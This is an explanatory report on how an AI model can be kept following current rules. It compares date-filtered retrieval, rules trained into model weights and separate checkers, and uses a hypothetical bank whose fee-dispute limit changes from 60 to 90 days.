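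### How retrieval works

Before any customer writes, software splits each document into passages, called chunks. The plain baseline system in *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) uses chunks of 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The stored vectors form the index.

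When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*, and the software compares *q* with the vector *d* of every chunk:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The closer the fraction is to 1, the more similar the texts. The software gives the language model the question and the highest-ranked chunks (five in Huwiler and colleagues' baseline), and the model writes the answer.

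This formula does not take dates into account. Suppose the hypothetical bank's store holds last year's fee schedule, which says "Customers may dispute a fee within 60 days of the charge", and this year's, which changes 60 to 90. On 10 May 2027 a customer asks whether it is too late to dispute a fee from 20 February. Both sentences match the question about equally well, so small differences in the surrounding text decide which one ranks higher. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes the same problem with a policy amended from 30 to 60 days. Splitting documents into chunks can make the problem worse, because a start date printed on the title page may end up in a different chunk from the limit.

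Embedding models are also poor at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that was good with numbers still wouldn't solve the bank's problem, because the customer mentions neither 60 nor 90. The date of the charge decides the case, and neither sentence contains a date to compare it with.

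### Filtering by date before ranking

The most direct remedy is to store each chunk's validity period in separate fields, next to the text. The search then has four steps:

1. Find the date that decides the case, here 20 February.
2. Discard every chunk whose validity period does not include that date.
3. Rank the remaining chunks by similarity.
4. Pass the best ones to the model.

Step 2 removes the 90-day sentence, however well it matches the question. If the software mistakenly uses 10 May, the day of the question, in step 1, it discards the 60-day sentence instead. A customer who asks about "that fee from last winter" gives no usable date, so the software has to look up the charge. Dates in the documents can also cause problems. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) is a benchmark built from Bangladeshi customs documents, 97 percent of which give dates in two calendars.

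Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe a commercial Chinese system, DeepKnown, that filters in this way by date, region and type of applicant. A model extracts the fields and people review them. Fields with low confidence are used only to adjust the ranking. If the filters leave too little evidence, the system relaxes them one at a time in a fixed order, and if there still isn't enough, it declines to answer.

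With separate fields, the software only has to update a link when a document is replaced. The developers considered writing a line such as "superseded by X" into each chunk, but the store usually has no record that a document is out of date until its replacement arrives, so the software would have to compute new vectors for the old text.

On 200 questions over about 73,000 documents, DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's Gemini File Search, a ready-made retrieval service, scored 88.1. DeepKnown's vendor ran the comparison, and the systems also differed in their language models, indexes and answer formats, so the result doesn't show how much the filters contributed. Google's service got zero for six empty answers and two without citations, which could explain up to 4 of the 9.6 points. Seven other answers had citations but were wrong. In one, the service gave a local allowance as 80,000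 yuan instead of the 200,000 set by the rule. Wang and colleagues don't trace any of the seven to an outdated document.

### A graph of versions

VersionRAG, a system built by Huwiler and colleagues, uses a graph to record how documents developed. The graph has five levels: categories, documents, versions, chunks and changes. To build it, VersionRAG uses a language model to read each document's title and version number from the opening pages. Software then groups each document's versions, links them in order and compares consecutive versions line by line. The language model describes each difference.

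A language model first classifies each question. For a question about content, the system restricts the similarity search to the right version. For a question about which versions exist or what changed, the system can follow the links in the graph.

The researchers wrote 100 questions about 34 software documents, such as questions about the status of a function in a particular release. They compared VersionRAG with plain retrieval and with GraphRAG, which also builds a graph but has no explicit links between versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the largest model tested, DeepSeek-R1 70B.

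| Type of question | Questions | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60 | 77 | 70 | 93 |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 35 | 80 | 100 |
| What changed | 20 | 25 | 30 | 70 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 64 | 90 |

Twenty of the content questions named a version. VersionRAG answered all of these correctly, while plain retrieval answered 55 percent correctly. VersionRAG also found six of ten changes that no change log mentioned, while the other systems found at most one. This would help a bank where someone edits the fee schedule without announcing it, although ten questions are a very small test. VersionRAG's advantage shrank with a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, with which it scored 55 percent and plain retrieval scored 47, partly because the smaller model more often misclassified the type of question.

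VersionRAG can't identify which version of a document applied on a given calendar date. This matters in the fee dispute because a customer knows when the bank charged a fee but not which edition of the fee schedule was in force. The bank would have to add the validity dates itself.

### Matching dates clause by clause

Even a correct date for each document may be too coarse. The bank's new policy might contain both the 60-day and the 90-day limit. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, therefore compare the date in a question with the validity periods of individual clauses. Their method takes the passages that an ordinary search has found and ranks them again. If the date falls within a clause's period, the distance is zero. Otherwise it is the time to the nearest end of the period. The new score combines this distance with the similarity:

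score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × e^(−γz)

Here *z* is the distance, rescaled so that the closest passage found has 0 and the furthest has 1. The parameter γ sets how quickly the date score falls with distance, and α sets how much dates count compared with wording. The method raises α when the question contains a precise date. The full distance also has three auxiliary terms involving the dates when the question and the document entered the system.

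For the fee from 20 February, the 60-day clause has a distance of zero and the 90-day clause a distance of nine days. If the search found only these two, *z* is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and the dates separate them clearly. If it also found a schedule that expired at the end of 2019, which is 2,608 days away, the *z* of the 90-day clause falls to 9/2,608, or about 0.003. With γ set to 1, that clause's date score is then 0.997, against 1 for the correct clause, and a slightly better match in wording could rank it first. A filter with correct dates is safer for a rule that changes overnight, because it removes any clause whose dates don't cover the fee, however small the gap.

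However, filtering did badly in Nam and colleagues' own test. They had a language model write, in Korean, successive versions of policies and 12,000 questions about them. They then scored each method from 0 to 1 on how near the top it ranked the right documents.

| Method, added to a keyword search | Score for the top five |
|---|---|
| No use of dates | 0.21 |
| Filter with rule-based dates | 0.17 |
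| TimelyRAG | 0.28 |
| Filter with the correct dates supplied | 0.33 |

The filter did better than TimelyRAG when it used dates from the answer key, but worse than a search that ignored dates when software had to work them out. Nam and colleagues don't explain the poor result. One possible reason is that a simple filter may discard old rules that still apply to some people, such as students who enrolled before a rule changed in 2021. TimelyRAG's largest improvement was 28.6 percent, from a low starting point. For university regulations, it raised the share of questions with a correct document in the top ten from 32 to 34 percent. It can't recover a document that the original search missed.

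Some systems favor newer documents, which is a poor substitute for using validity dates, because a fee limit that has applied since 2020 is as valid as one that took effect last week. Xu's scoring formula includes a freshness component that, by default, halves every 30 days while a rule is in force and drops to 0.05 once the rule expires. After about 130 days, a valid rule therefore gets a lower freshness score than an expired one. The formula also weighs similarity, the reliability of the source and links to other documents. On a small synthetic test, it put the right passage first 62 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for plain retrieval.

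### Why the store has to keep old versions

If the 60-day schedule were deleted on 1 March, searches could no longer return it, and the assistant would wrongly tell the customer with the February fee that 90 days apply, citing a genuine policy.

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, measured this error on French tax law. Article 219 of the tax code, for example, set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓ percent in 2018, and the rate fell in steps to 25 percent in 2022 under the same article number. The researchers collected 32,436 versions of such articles and wrote 209 questions about less familiar figures that applied on a given date. Eleven language models answered the questions under different conditions. The table shows how often, on average, the models gave both the right article and the right figure.

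| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% |
| The right article, current version only | 2.7% |
| The right article, version for the date in question | 99.1% |
| Results of a real search over all versions | 98.3% |

The low scores largely result from the test's design. It excluded questions that any of the models could answer from memory, and in 208 of the 209 cases the current text doesn't contain the right figure. So 2.7 percent is a poor guide to how often a legal assistant errs in general. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative, because only the version changed, and nearly all the errors disappeared with the right version.

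The search in the last row used a different order from the four-step filter. It first looked for the right article, using an index with up to three versions of each, and then picked the version that applied on the relevant date. This avoids storing vectors for every version of an article, which matters when one article has 94. The search was easier than a bank's would be because most of the questions named the article.

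### When the model trusts an outdated document

If an outdated passage gets through, a language model may follow it even when it would have answered correctly without any documents. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. Each case included a question, the old and new answers, and a short document supporting each answer. They counted a model as "poisoned" if it answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after receiving the outdated document.

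Twelve models first answered the medical questions without documents. They got 88 to 100 percent right when the guidance had changed long ago, but only 61 to 90 percent when the change was recent, which is a good reason to give them documents. Four of the models then received outdated documents in all four fields, with an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. The table shows the percentage of their correct answers that became wrong.

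| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 62 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 61 | 25 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |

The larger models were not consistently more resistant. In a separate test of the newer GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of the model's 83 correct medical answers. It also overturned 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

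Part of the effect comes from telling the model to follow the document. When the researchers removed that instruction and gave the document a neutral heading, the rates in medicine fell from 75 to 37 percent for the small Qwen model and from 66 to 30 percent for the small Llama model. But a company that wants answers based on its policies will probably include such an instruction, and it has good reason to. When the researchers supplied the current medical document instead, the open models they tested corrected 97 to 100 percent of their earlier mistakes. A bank's assistant may be even more vulnerable to an outdated document, because the model is unlikely to have learned the bank's own fee limit and so has no correct answer to compare with the old one.

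Asking a model whether a document is out of date doesn't reliably help. The small Llama model labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also mislabeled 39 of the 87 current ones. When it had to answer questions from the outdated documents, it still usually answered incorrectly.

### Telling the model when a rule expired

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models could use dates. For each of 50 reversals, they showed each model the same old document twice, once with a question date when the guidance still applied and once with a later date. A model that used the dates correctly should give the old answer for the first date and the new answer for the second. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases. Llama switched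 in 47 when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. The small models also improved, but much less.

A document's date shows when someone wrote it, but a ten-year-old rule may still be in force. To check whether a rule still applies by comparing dates, a model needs the date the rule ended. When researchers copied the large models' internal state for the question date from one prompt into the other, the models moved toward the other answer. The parts of the models involved also handled ordinary number comparisons.

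The bank can apply this finding with little effort by keeping the dates in separate fields, as DeepKnown does, and having software print them above each passage it sends to the model, in a sentence such as "This limit applies only to fees charged before 1 March 2027." The fields are easy to update, and the model receives an explicit statement of when each passage applies.

Ranking by date helped less than stating the expiry. The researchers built a search that gave equal weight to similarity and recency, with a bonus for text with a notice that it replaced an earlier rule. When the dates were correct, the search reduced the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models and two fields. For GPT-4o in medicine, the rate fell only from 62 to 53 percent. When the dates were wrong, the search never selected the current document.

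### Applying the right version to a case

The French questions asked for a single figure, which a model can copy from the text. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, set a harder task, in which models had to decide short cases under German statutes. A language model generated 697 cases with answers, and legal experts accepted 312 of them, of three types:

- In 115 cases, the law changed after the model's training data ended. For example, a tenant objects to an eviction by e-mail in February 2025, which became valid that January.
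- In 113 cases, an older version applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017, five months before the law allowed this without a judge.
- In 84 cases, the answer depends on several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

The study tested five models, two on the first type of case and three on the others. They answered from memory, with web search, or with one of two systems that extracted the date of the facts and removed all versions of the statute not valid then. One system searched the remaining text by similarity, and the other let the model choose paragraphs from the statute's table of contents. The table shows the percentage of cases with a fully correct outcome, according to an LLM judge that mostly agreed with a legal expert.

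| Cases and model | Memory | Web search | Date filter, similarity | Date filter, contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent change, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Recent change, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| Older version, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Older version, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| Older version, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
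| Several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| Several provisions, DeepSeek v3.2 | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

The date filters cut failures on recent changes from 60 or more in 100 cases to 17 or fewer. The two ways of choosing text gave similar results, which suggests that getting the right version matters more than how the system searches. Prior and colleagues also report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter for some of the questions, but they give no figures.

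Web search was a less dependable remedy. It did much worse on cases set before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines tend to return current versions of a law.

Even the filtered systems made many errors. Some outcomes are a yes or no, so a model can get them right by luck. On the recent changes, the judge found the legal reasoning fully correct in only about half the cases when the models used a filter, and in none when they answered from memory. ChatGPT-5.2 also declined to answer 20 of the 84 cases with several provisions when it used the similarity search. These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may reason better from the same text. For the bank, the remaining risk is that the assistant receives the correct 60-day clause but miscounts the days. Ordinary code could do the counting instead.

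### Evidence from deployed systems

All of these results come from tests. None of the studies documents a deployed assistant that misled a customer because its store held an outdated document, so they can't show how often this happens. The known incidents don't establish such a case either, because the tribunal never learned the source of the Air Canada chatbot's error, and Grok's outdated instructions reached the model through its prompt. A company would need a record of the passages the model received to establish the cause of such an error, and customers never see that record.

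### Version number, effective date and rollback

A document store can number each version of a document, so that an answer can cite the version it used. To reproduce an old answer, a bank also needs to know the state of the whole index at the time, because adding an unrelated document can change which passages rank highest.

Effective dates work particularly well in a document store because a filter can apply them before the model sees any text, rather than relying on the model to apply a date in its prompt. The store should also record when each document arrived, as the bank's bitemporal table does. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) includes the distinction between these two dates in its tests for legal retrieval, along with whether a system can report that no version was in force on a given date.

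Rollback is possible if the store archives old versions, as Xu's design does, and the bank can withdraw one document without touching the others. None of these studies tested a rollback. Marking a document as withdrawn works only if the search checks the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of five memory systems for AI agents, points out that a revoked policy still passes every check of its origin because it came from the company. The bank also has to restore the previous version's dates. If it withdraws the 90-day schedule but the 60-day one still ends on 28 February, the filter will find no rule for a fee charged in March.

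## Rules trained into the model's weights

A bank can avoid outdated passages altogether by training the fee policy into the model's weights, but the rule then becomes harder to change.

### Why a developer would train a rule in

One reason to train rules into the weights is to avoid processing a long policy with every question. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* estimates that the policies in commercial assistants run from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a typical question has 50 to 200. In that study, training the policy into the model shortened its input by up to 94 percent and cut the time needed to process it by up to 86 percent. Caching the start of the prompt can save some of that time without any training.

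A trained-in rule also applies wherever the company uses the model, including in a voice assistant whose prompt the company forgot to update. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for training instructions in, which is that users can't extract instructions that aren't in the input. Companies that supply models to others also want some rules to hold whatever a customer writes in the system prompt. Users can't delete a trained-in rule, but they may still persuade the model to break it.

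### How training puts a rule into the weights

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on example conversations in which an assistant handles disputes correctly, without including the policy in the input. The model learns the policy only from these examples, so it needs many. Developers can also continue the model's original training on text about the policy, such as paraphrases, questions and answers, and worked cases.

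In a third method, distillation, a "teacher" model that has the policy in its prompt trains a "student" that doesn't. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write its own answers and compare its probabilities for each next token *y* with the teacher's. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ student(y) × ln(student(y) / teacher(y))

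Suppose the student gives "60" and "90" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher, which can read the new policy, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two models match. Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy and less damage to the model's other abilities than with earlier methods.

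OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 to teach models to reason from a written safety policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how developers build the training data. They give a reasoning model a request and the relevant policies, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developers then delete the policies from the input, use another model to filter out poor examples, and train on the rest. The trained model learns to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before answering.

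Later methods try to turn a new policy into new behavior more directly. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) has the model write a guideline for a newly observed kind of attack, then trains the model to follow it. *PolicyAlign* (2026) starts from the policy text, measures how much the text changes the model's behavior on each example, and uses that measurement to choose what to train on. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged and has the model reason about the specification when it answers, because training is costly when specifications change often.

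### CC-Gen and nested conditions

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on amending a policy that a model has been trained to follow. They built CC-Gen, a program that generates artificial policies with matching databases, tools and user requests. A typical policy requires the agent to look up records in three linked databases, calculate several values from them, such as an average or the number of entries above 50, and submit the results with a tool. The agent succeeds only if every action is correct. The rules are arbitrary, so a model can't know them from its general training.

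CC-Gen can vary how deeply a policy nests its conditions. The fee rule has a depth of two, because the agent first checks whether the charge came before 1 March and then compares the number of days with that period's limit. The table shows the percentage of requests that models completed with the policy in the prompt. Each policy had five tasks with five values to calculate.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
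|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 82 | 62 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 35 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30 | 17 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 7 | 4 | 1 |

With twelve tasks, Qwen-3-32B's score fell from 71 percent at depth 1 to 11 percent at depth 3. The number of databases made little difference. Current models would probably do much better, but the researchers needed models whose weights they could train.

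### Two ways of training in the same policy

Liu and colleagues trained two of these models. For ordinary fine-tuning, they used 1,000 to 30,000 complete examples with the reasoning written out. They replaced the policy in each example with an identifier such as "#P12301", which the model learned to associate with the rules.

The paper's own method, category-aware policy continued pretraining (CAP-CPT), adds a training stage before the ordinary fine-tuning. To prepare the text for this stage, a language model sorts the policy into facts, rules of behavior, simple conditions and complex conditions. It then writes training text to suit each kind, such as questions and answers about facts, and thousands of worked scenarios for the complex conditions. The table gives success rates in percent. The prompt included the policy only for the first column of figures.

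| Model and depth | Policy in prompt, no training | Fine-tuning, 1,000 examples | Fine-tuning, 30,000 examples | CAP-CPT, 1,000 examples | CAP-CPT, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, depth 1 | 7 | 4 | 98 | 57 | 99 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, depth 3 | 1 | 0 | 52 | 36 | 85 |
| Qwen-3-32B, depth 1 | 82 | 3 | 78 | 44 | 80 |
| Qwen-3-32B, depth 3 | 53 | 1 | 36 | 16 | 47 |

Training greatly improved the weaker model, but the stronger one did slightly worse than it had with the policy in its prompt. The stronger model reached 58 percent only when the researchers combined CAP-CPT with examples containing the model's own reasoning. The columns with 1,000 examples understate how much data CAP-CPT needs, because a policy with five tasks can require up to 125,000 generated scenarios in addition to those examples.

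On a simplified version of tau-bench's retail tasks, Qwen-3-32B succeeded in 27.0 percent of cases with the policy in the prompt, 23.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 28.7 percent with CAP-CPT. There are 115 retail tasks, so CAP-CPT's improvement over the prompt amounts to two tasks.

### Amending a trained-in policy

Liu and colleagues then tested what happens when a trained-in policy changes. In their override test, the prompt gives the policy's identifier and lists the parts that have changed. If the bank had trained in the 60-day limit, it could add the 90-day limit this way without retraining. In their substitution test, the prompt contains an entire new policy. The results are percentages for Qwen-3-32B at depth 3.

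| Test | Policy in prompt, no training | Fine-tuning, 1,000 examples | Fine-tuning, 30,000 examples | CAP-CPT, 1,000 examples | CAP-CPT, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in policy, unchanged | 53 | 1 | 36 | 16 | 47 |
| Override: some rules changed in the prompt | 53 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Substitution: new policy in the prompt | 53 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored zero on the override test at every amount of training data tested. CAP-CPT scored at most 25 percent, or 27 percent when the researchers left out the worked scenarios. They suggest that without the scenarios, the model memorized the policy less firmly and so adapted more easily.

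One wrong value is enough to fail a request, so a score of zero doesn't mean the model always applied the old rule. In the substitution test, the model had a complete new policy in its prompt and still failed, so it had apparently lost most of its ability to work from a policy document. Its score on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, barely changed, so a bank that checked only that score would have missed the damage.

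The fine-tuned model also scored zero on questions about its policy, while the model before fine-tuning scored 76 out of 100 when given the policy in its prompt. The fine-tuned model had learned to complete the tasks but couldn't explain the rules, which a customer would want to know if the bank refused their dispute.

The experiment has clear limits. The tasks are artificial, each conversation has a single request, and each figure comes from one run. The researchers trained only two models, both with 32 billion parameters, and report override results for one of them. The untrained model scores 53 percent in all three tests, so they may have reused its ordinary score instead of testing it on amended policies. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the untrained model has the whole policy in its prompt while the trained one has to combine an amendment with rules it learned in training.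 But a bank that trained its policy into a model to shorten its prompts would face the same difficulty.

### Attempts to make amendments work

*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, by an overlapping group of researchers, reports better override results with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its method, TriMPI, first trains the model on the policy text and example answers. During the reinforcement stage, the model makes half of its attempts with the policy in the prompt, but the training program treats those answers as if the policy had not been there. The model can then learn from successful answers it would rarely have produced without seeing the policy.

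The experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters that accepts images as well as text. One test policy was a tree of conditions about objects in a picture, up to six levels deep. The other had 24 rules for choosing a version of a software tool based on a user's account details, such as the number of credits. In the override test, the model received either a completely new tree under the old name or only the tool rules that had changed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

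| Training | New decision tree | Changed tool rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoned examples | 16 | 42 |
| The same plus reinforcement learning | 31 | 51 |
| TriMPI | 49 | 67 |

TriMPI's accuracy on the tool rules still fell 19 points from 86 percent after the amendment. The untrained model was very weak, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 got 90 percent right with the original decision tree in its prompt. Better training can therefore preserve more of a model's flexibility, but a strong model with a prompt might still be the better choice.

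A model that has learned a policy can become less accurate when the same policy is also in its prompt. When the researchers put the original policy back into the prompt, TriMPI's accuracy fell from 66 to 35 percent on the decision tree and from 86 to 71 percent on the tool rules. Wang and colleagues tested models that had learned a prompt through distillation and found that restoring the prompt clearly reduced accuracy in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. On medical exam questions, for example, a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 75 to 65 percent, and the model got 16 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong.

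To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a penalty during training whenever the student's answers with the prompt differ from its answers without it. The small Llama model then scored 75 percent with or without the prompt. Across the 14 combinations, the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was added fell by an average of 7 percentage points. But a model trained to ignore whether its old policy is in the prompt might also ignore an amendment to that policy. Wang and colleagues didn't test amended prompts, and they ran each experiment only once.

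How a company words an amendment may also matter. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier experiments on facts that models had learned in general training. In one, researchers only swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their learned answer in 47 percent of cases. In the other, a fluent passage supported the new claim, and models followed it in 96 percent of cases. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were more likely than untuned ones to reject a short false statement, but this difference almost disappeared when a coherent passage supported the statement. A bank might therefore do better to explain the new limit and its start date in full than to add "limit: 90 days". However, a policy that a company has trained into a model with thousands of examples could be harder to override than a general fact.

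### Retraining as an update

If the model doesn't reliably follow an amendment in its prompt, the bank has to train it again. *PolicyAlign* notes that someone must first turn the new policy into training data, that training on only the new data can make a model lose what it learned earlier, and that full retraining is too expensive.

The bank also needs to review its old training data. Suppose the data includes a conversation in which the assistant refuses a dispute 70 days after the charge. The refusal is still correct for a charge from February but wrong for one from March. If the conversation doesn't mention the charge date and the bank adds new examples without changing the old ones, the model will learn from contradictory examples.

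In *Change-Provenant Supervision*, Salas (2026) tested a way to find training examples that a rule change has made wrong. Each of 80 examples had recorded links to the rules behind it. Six invented amendments made examples wrong in 40 instances. Following the links found all 40, along with 16 examples that were still correct. When Salas removed one important link per amendment, the search missed six of the 40. Salas concludes that the links help plan the work, but that a developer should check every example they keep against the current rules.

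Training on a policy can also damage unrelated behavior. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* reports a safety test in which models judged whether responses were harmful. Average accuracy across three policies fell from 87 percent to 68 percent after fine-tuning on reasoned examples, and to 76 percent with TriMPI. The effect on general knowledge depended on the training data. After fine-tuning on the 451 tool examples, the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, fell from 32 to 10 percent, close to guessing on an exam where most questions have ten options. With TriMPI it rose to 36 percent. Fine-tuning on the larger decision-tree datasets didn't lower the score. The policies had nothing to do with harmful content or exam questions, so testing only whether the models followed them would not have revealed these losses.

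Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, a method called replay. *PolicyMem* (2026) combines replay with a separate memory slot for each new policy. Adding a slot leaves the old ones unchanged, but the training that follows can still change how the model applies earlier policies, so *PolicyMem* tests the model on old and new policies separately.

Another option is to keep the rules in the input after training. The checker in *BabelSafe* was trained on its rules in two stages and also receives them as input when it classifies a text. After the second stage, it did about equally well on cases under old and new rules, scoring 0.97 for both on the simplest requests. The old and new rules were tested on different cases, so these scores don't show whether performance on the old rules fell during the update. They do suggest that a model can learn how to apply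 policies in general and take the current wording from its input.

### Changing one rule alone

Researchers have also tried to edit a single fact in a model's weights or make the model unlearn it. This is difficult because other answers depend on that fact. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on these "ripple effects", which found that a model trained mainly to memorize a statement often fails to draw its logical consequences or combine it with other facts. If the dispute limit were edited from 60 to 90 days, an assistant might state the new limit correctly but still calculate the last day for a dispute from the old one. The edit also has to change the answer for some customers and leave it the same for others, so the assistant might wrongly apply the 90-day limit to the February fee. None of the studies described here edits one business rule and then checks everything that depends on it,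 so it is unclear how well this would work for a bank.

A retrained model may also behave just as it did before. Salas compared two adapters for the same Qwen model. An adapter is a small set of additional weights trained while the main model stays unchanged. One adapter was trained on examples that followed the old rules and the other on examples that followed the new ones, and the two sets of examples gave contradictory answers in 32 cases. When Salas left the rules out of the prompt, the two adapters produced identical plans for all 80 test inputs. Salas takes this as evidence that behavior alone can't establish which rules a model learned from. The bank therefore can't assume from a completed training run that the assistant has learned the new limit.

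### How the Model Spec and Claude's constitution reach models

Large AI developers face the same problem with the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as a target for training and testing, not a description of how current models behave. OpenAI revises it repeatedly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the changes made on 18 August 2026 included clarifying how assistants should respond to false premises and removing outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models.

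It can be hard to tell when such a change has taken effect. A tester can check a 90-day limit with a few questions, but a change in how a model responds to false premises may show up only across many conversations.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles for its Claude models with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind its principles. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the text to write training examples and rank possible answers. An edit therefore can't change Claude's behavior until there is new training data and another round of training.

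Little is publicly known about how long a revised rule takes to reach a deployed model. OpenAI's release of a revised Model Spec in 2025 didn't immediately change how ChatGPT behaved, according to a report by Kylie Robison of The Verge that Techyes reposted. In the 27 October 2025 version, which Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* reproduces, OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the spec. The August 2026 notice describes the changes to the text but names no model trained on them. OpenAI dates its documents and models but doesn't publish which version of the spec each model was trained on, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. They could estimate it by putting the same questions to each new model. OpenAI has made this easier by publishing some of its own test prompts, which it announced with the 2025 revision.

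### Version number, effective date and rollback

A bank can number each set of weights and record which policy text and examples went into it. It needs these records because tests may not reveal the difference, as Salas's identical adapters show. If the bank uses another company's model, it also has to request a fixed version. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that the name "chat-latest" began to point to a newer model on 6 August 2026, so software that used this name got different weights though the customer had changed nothing.

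A rule trained into the weights takes effect when the bank switches to the new weights, and the model then applies it to February and March fees alike unless it has learned to distinguish them. Training in that distinction adds a level of nesting, and nested conditions were the hardest for Liu and colleagues' models to learn. The bank could instead train in both versions of the policy under separate identifiers and have ordinary code choose one by the charge date. Liu and colleagues trained four policies into one model with almost no loss of accuracy, but they didn't test two versions of the same policy that differ in a single number.

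A bank that runs the model itself and has kept the old weights can easily roll back, but this restores every old behavior, including faults that later training fixed. Keeping the fee policy in a separate adapter would limit this, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) makes adapters faster by generating them directly from a document. However, an adapter works only with the model it was made for, and a supplier can withdraw that model. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. A bank that depends on a retired model can't return to an earlier version of it and has to train the policy into a new model.

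## Rules enforced by a separate checker

If a bank can't be sure that its assistant will follow a new rule given through a prompt, a retrieved passage or training, the bank can use a separate checker to review each answer or action before it takes effect. The bank can then update the checker without changing the assistant.

### Two kinds of checker

One kind of checker is a language model that reads the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. The model receives a written policy and a text, such as an assistant's draft answer, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. An operator changes the rule by editing the policy text. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and often starts a product launch with strict policies that it adjusts as it learns about the risks. In some launches, this kind of checking has used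 up to 16 percent of the total computing power.

The other kind is an ordinary program that allows or blocks an action. It receives a few facts about the action and returns a yes or no. For the hypothetical bank's fee disputes, the program could be this short:

```python
def may_file_dispute(charged, raised):
    limit = 90 if charged >= date(2027, 3, 1) else 60
    return 0 <= (raised - charged).days <= limit
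```

On 10 May, the program correctly refuses the dispute about the fee from 20 February and allows the one about the fee from 2 March. The bank could also have the program look up the limit in the bitemporal table, so a new limit would require no new code.

The program can't work out what a customer wants. Suppose someone writes, "What is this fee from the week before my holiday? I never agreed to it." A language model has to decide whether this is a dispute or just a question, and which fee it concerns. Software can then look up the charge date in the bank's records. The date of the dispute may need more interpretation, for instance if the customer complained by phone three weeks earlier.

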